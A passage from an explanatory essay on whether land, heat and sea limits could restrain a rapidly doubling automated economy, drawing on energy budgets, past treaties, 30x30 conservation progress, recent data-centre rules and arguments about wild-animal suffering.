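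| Version of the budget | Solar (TW) | Nuclear heat (TW) | Total compared with today's 19 TW | Years to use it up, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel heat ignored | 59 | 51 | 5.8 times | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Panel heat counted, darker desert | 59 | 7 | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Panel heat counted, bright desert | 41 | 0 | 2.1 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Builders could recover the full budget on bright desert by whitening extra ground to reflect more sunlight, but they would need nearly 1.6 per cent of the land instead of 1 per cent.

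A slow start would give governments more time. If energy use followed the path in Binder's model of the transition, the largest version of the budget would last seven and a half years after full automation. If energy use kept growing at last year's rate of 1.7 per cent, the same budget would last about a century.

If the limits on land and heat were ten times higher, a machine economy that doubled every year would reach them only 3.3 years later, and its heat alone would then reach the planetary boundary for radiative forcing.

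The budget is also generous because of what it omits. It sets aside no land for factories, mines, roads or power lines, and it ignores the ocean. Fossil fuels already release about a third of the heat it allows, so reactors could use the full allowance only if the economy stopped burning them. Greenhouse gases have pushed radiative forcing to about three times its boundary, so any new heat would worsen an existing breach. The budget also leaves out pollution. If solar film supplied 59 TW, 36,000 tonnes of lead would escape from it each year, even with 99 per cent recycling. Today's solar parks would supply only about 15 TW from the same land.

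### How each limit would move the harm elsewhere

If governments limited only land use, owners could build nuclear reactors. At the power density Lovering and colleagues found for nuclear plants and their mines, 1 per cent of the land could hold reactors producing about 1,100 TW of electricity. The reactors would release about 3,400 TW of heat, enough to warm the planet by about 5 °C in the long run.

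If governments limited only heat, forests would be attractive sites for solar film because it adds little heat there. A heat cap of 0.1 watts per square metre, averaged over the planet, would let film cover nearly 13 million square kilometres of forest, about 30 per cent of the world's total, and supply 510 TW.

If land and heat were both limited, owners could build at sea, where film on 1 per cent of the ocean could supply 144 TW. Open water reflects less light than the film, so floating panels might add no new heat. They would use no land and would not count towards HANPP, but they would shade the plankton beneath them. Workable rules would need separate limits for land, heat and sea, and another for space once industry there was large enough to matter.

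### Would someone always say yes?

Binder doubts that restraint could last. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, industry would move to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never fade, so he concludes that "someone would say yes".

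His argument is strongest where industry provides military power. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times its rival's output, and an automated economy could build weapons without workers and use them with few soldiers. Past treaties show what has made countries accept limits, though none restrained anything as valuable as this kind of growth.

**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy ozone, such as the CFCs in old refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations has joined. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Sakschewski and colleagues put the ozone layer at 285.7 Dobson units in 2025, where a higher number means more ozone overhead. That is above the safe minimum of 277, and ozone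 is one of two planetary boundaries that humanity has not breached.

Trade restrictions could work against a machine economy only while it still needed imports. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so exporters could withhold them from a country that broke an agreement. Governments would have to reach that agreement before the economy could make all its own inputs. A harder problem is that nothing can substitute for having more industry than a rival in the way that solar power can substitute for coal.

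The ozone treaty also shows how long cheating can go unnoticed. Factories in eastern China secretly resumed making one banned CFC after 2012, but scientists didn't report the rise in emissions until 2018. An economy that doubled every year could grow more than 30-fold in five years. Large industry would be much easier to spot than those factories, though, because solar film covers large areas and reactors release heat that satellites can see. Detecting a cheat would probably be easier than agreeing how to respond.

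**The Antarctic Treaty** of 1959 bans military bases and lets members inspect one another's stations at any time. A later agreement bans mining. The treaty has lasted partly because Antarctica is remote and nobody has found a profitable way to mine it. Cooperation has been weaker where there is money to make. For example, Russia and China have repeatedly blocked proposals for marine reserves in the fishing grounds around the continent. A treaty limiting a machine economy could include the same right to inspect, but its members would stand to profit from breaking the limits.

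**The Outer Space Treaty** of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, a ban that was fairly easy to accept because missiles on the ground and in submarines worked better. It also forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. The treaty does not limit how much industry anyone may build in space or how much sunlight it may block. Article IX requires countries to consult before activities that could harmfully interfere with those of other countries in space, but it gives no one a veto. Another treaty, in force since 1978, bans hostile changes to the environment, which might cover deliberate dimming but probably not dimming as a side effect of business.

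**The Washington Naval Treaty** of 1922 is a closer precedent, because it limited industrial products that gave countries military power. The five largest navies accepted ceilings on their total tonnage of battleships, which were expensive and easy to count. They then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s when it would no longer accept a smaller share than Britain and the United States. The treaty partly restrained the navies for about 14 years, long enough for an economy that doubled every year to grow 16,000-fold.

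### Progress towards protecting 30 per cent

In 2022 almost every country agreed to conserve at least 30 per cent of the world's land and inland waters, and 30 per cent of its seas, by 2030. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* reports that about 20 per cent of land, 10 per cent of the sea and only 1.5 per cent of the high seas, which belong to no country, are protected. Existing pledges would bring protected land and inland waters to roughly 23 per cent by 2030, according to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*. Campaign for Nature expects about 12 per cent of the sea to be protected by then.

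Governments have missed such a deadline before. They promised to protect 10 per cent of the ocean by 2020, but IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) did not announce that they had done so until April 2026. A treaty that came into force in January 2026 lets countries create reserves on the high seas, which cover more than 60 per cent of the ocean. Without it, governments would have little legal means of keeping floating industry out of those waters.

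Designating land as protected often does little to preserve it. Campaign for Nature found that managers have reported assessments of how well they protect their sites for fewer than 7 per cent of protected areas. Of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, 73 per cent lost some habitat between 2003 and 2019, for a total of 1.14 million square kilometres. Solar film over that area could supply 46 TW. Areas under the strictest rules lost less, which suggests that enforcement works where governments attempt it.

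The 30 per cent goal carries no penalties, and each country decides how much to contribute. A United Nations review found that countries were falling short on 22 of the 23 nature targets they set in 2022 (Dwyer, *COP17*, 2026). Governments responded in October with a plan called the Yerevan Pathway and nearly $2 billion in new money (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). Campaign for Nature estimates that meeting the 30 per cent goal will require another $75 billion to $150 billion a year.

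Conservation also needs the consent of people who already live on the land. Campaign for Nature estimates that Indigenous and traditional territories could cover more than a third of the world's land, and the 2022 agreement requires governments to respect the rights of the people there. IIED's *Achieving 30x30* describes progress on this part of the goal as uneven. A government that evicted these people to create reserves would lose allies who have often looked after the land for generations.

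### What would have to be different

These precedents support Binder's doubts about a permanent worldwide ban, but they are weaker evidence against a ceiling that leaves room for growth. Countries have accepted limits when they could check on one another, when they gave up little by complying, and when staying outside the agreement put them at a disadvantage. A budget of 110 TW would let every country grow before the limit affected it. The limit would be harder to maintain once the budget ran out, because any country that kept expanding would then gain power over those that stopped.

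Competition might not last either. In the episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world and become militarily dominant. Such a country would no longer need to expand to protect itself and could impose limits on everyone else. Whether it did so would depend on its rulers or machines, and no treaty could force them to.

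### Rules for data centres in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to restrict data centres, one kind of machine industry, though mainly to protect power grids and local residents. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first American state to pause new large data centres, for up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), the pause covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. Hochul's wider plan would make developers help pay for grid upgrades.

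Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict data centres, but towns and counties have passed most of the limits now in force. Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause before New York's governor ordered one, but Maine's governor vetoed it. The politics have shifted partly because residents object. Brown (2026), in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*, reports vocal opposition at public meetings and state capitols across the country.

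New York will be an early test of Binder's claim that industry moves to neighbouring places. Large projects seeking a total of more than 12 gigawatts were waiting for grid connections there, and developers could take many of them to other states. Texas has chosen to attract data centres, but a law it passed in 2025 requires new users of more than 75 megawatts to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency.

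As a first step, the European Commission proposed a rating scheme in September 2026 for data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. The scheme would cover energy use, water use and the reuse of waste heat, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December. Nordqvist's *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027.

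None of these measures caps the total energy that data centres use. An efficiency standard limits the energy each centre wastes, but companies can build more centres. Warming homes with a data centre's heat saves fuel, but the heat still ends up in the environment. The 12 gigawatts waiting in New York are about a nine-thousandth of the combined budget. These rules matter here mainly because they give officials practice in metering, licensing and refusing large machine industries.

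### What strict limits would cost people

A common objection is that such limits would deny people enormous benefits. For example, giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American could take 190 TW or more, well above the combined budget.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because only about 6 TW of today's energy supply does useful work. The budget's 76 TW of electricity could do roughly 12 times as much. The strictest version, which counts the heat from solar panels on bright desert, allows 41 TW, enough to do between six and seven times as much. The objection therefore has force against the strictest version but little against the most generous one, provided people get most of the power and don't have to compete for it with machines that build more machines.

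Even 41 TW, divided equally, would give each person about 5 kilowatts of electricity. The average American uses about 9 kilowatts of primary energy today, of which perhaps 3 do useful work. Medical research would suffer little, since 41 TW is more than 700 times what all the world's data centres use. But countries would probably not divide the budget equally. If each received a share proportional to its present energy use, the limits would preserve today's inequality, and poor countries would have good reason to refuse them.

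Some people care most about how large civilisation could eventually become. On that view, protecting Earth would sacrifice very little once industry could grow in space, but delaying that growth by even a few years would matter more.

### Is preserving ecosystems clearly good?

Some writers on wild-animal suffering question the purpose of these limits. Most animals have far more young than can survive. If a pair of fish lays a million eggs and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the young live long enough to replace their parents. Many of the others starve or are eaten soon after hatching. If these young animals can feel pain, suffering could outweigh pleasure in nature as a whole. Brian Tomasik suggests that people may have reduced suffering by appropriating plant growth, because what remains supports fewer insects.

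The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave an early version of the argument in 1995, using a model in which evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the model and concluded that either suffering or enjoyment could be greater. Nobody knows whether insects and newly hatched fish feel pain, or how to weigh a short, bad death against the life before it. Other people value species and living landscapes for reasons unrelated to the balance of pleasure and pain.

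If the argument is right, leaving more plant growth for other species is not good in itself. But the argument gives little support to letting an industry destroy ecosystems by accident. Heat and pollution would kill animals painfully, and the machines that replaced them might have welfare of their own. People could not bring back extinct species, but if they kept ecosystems alive, they could learn more and later help wild animals, for instance with vaccines or contraception.
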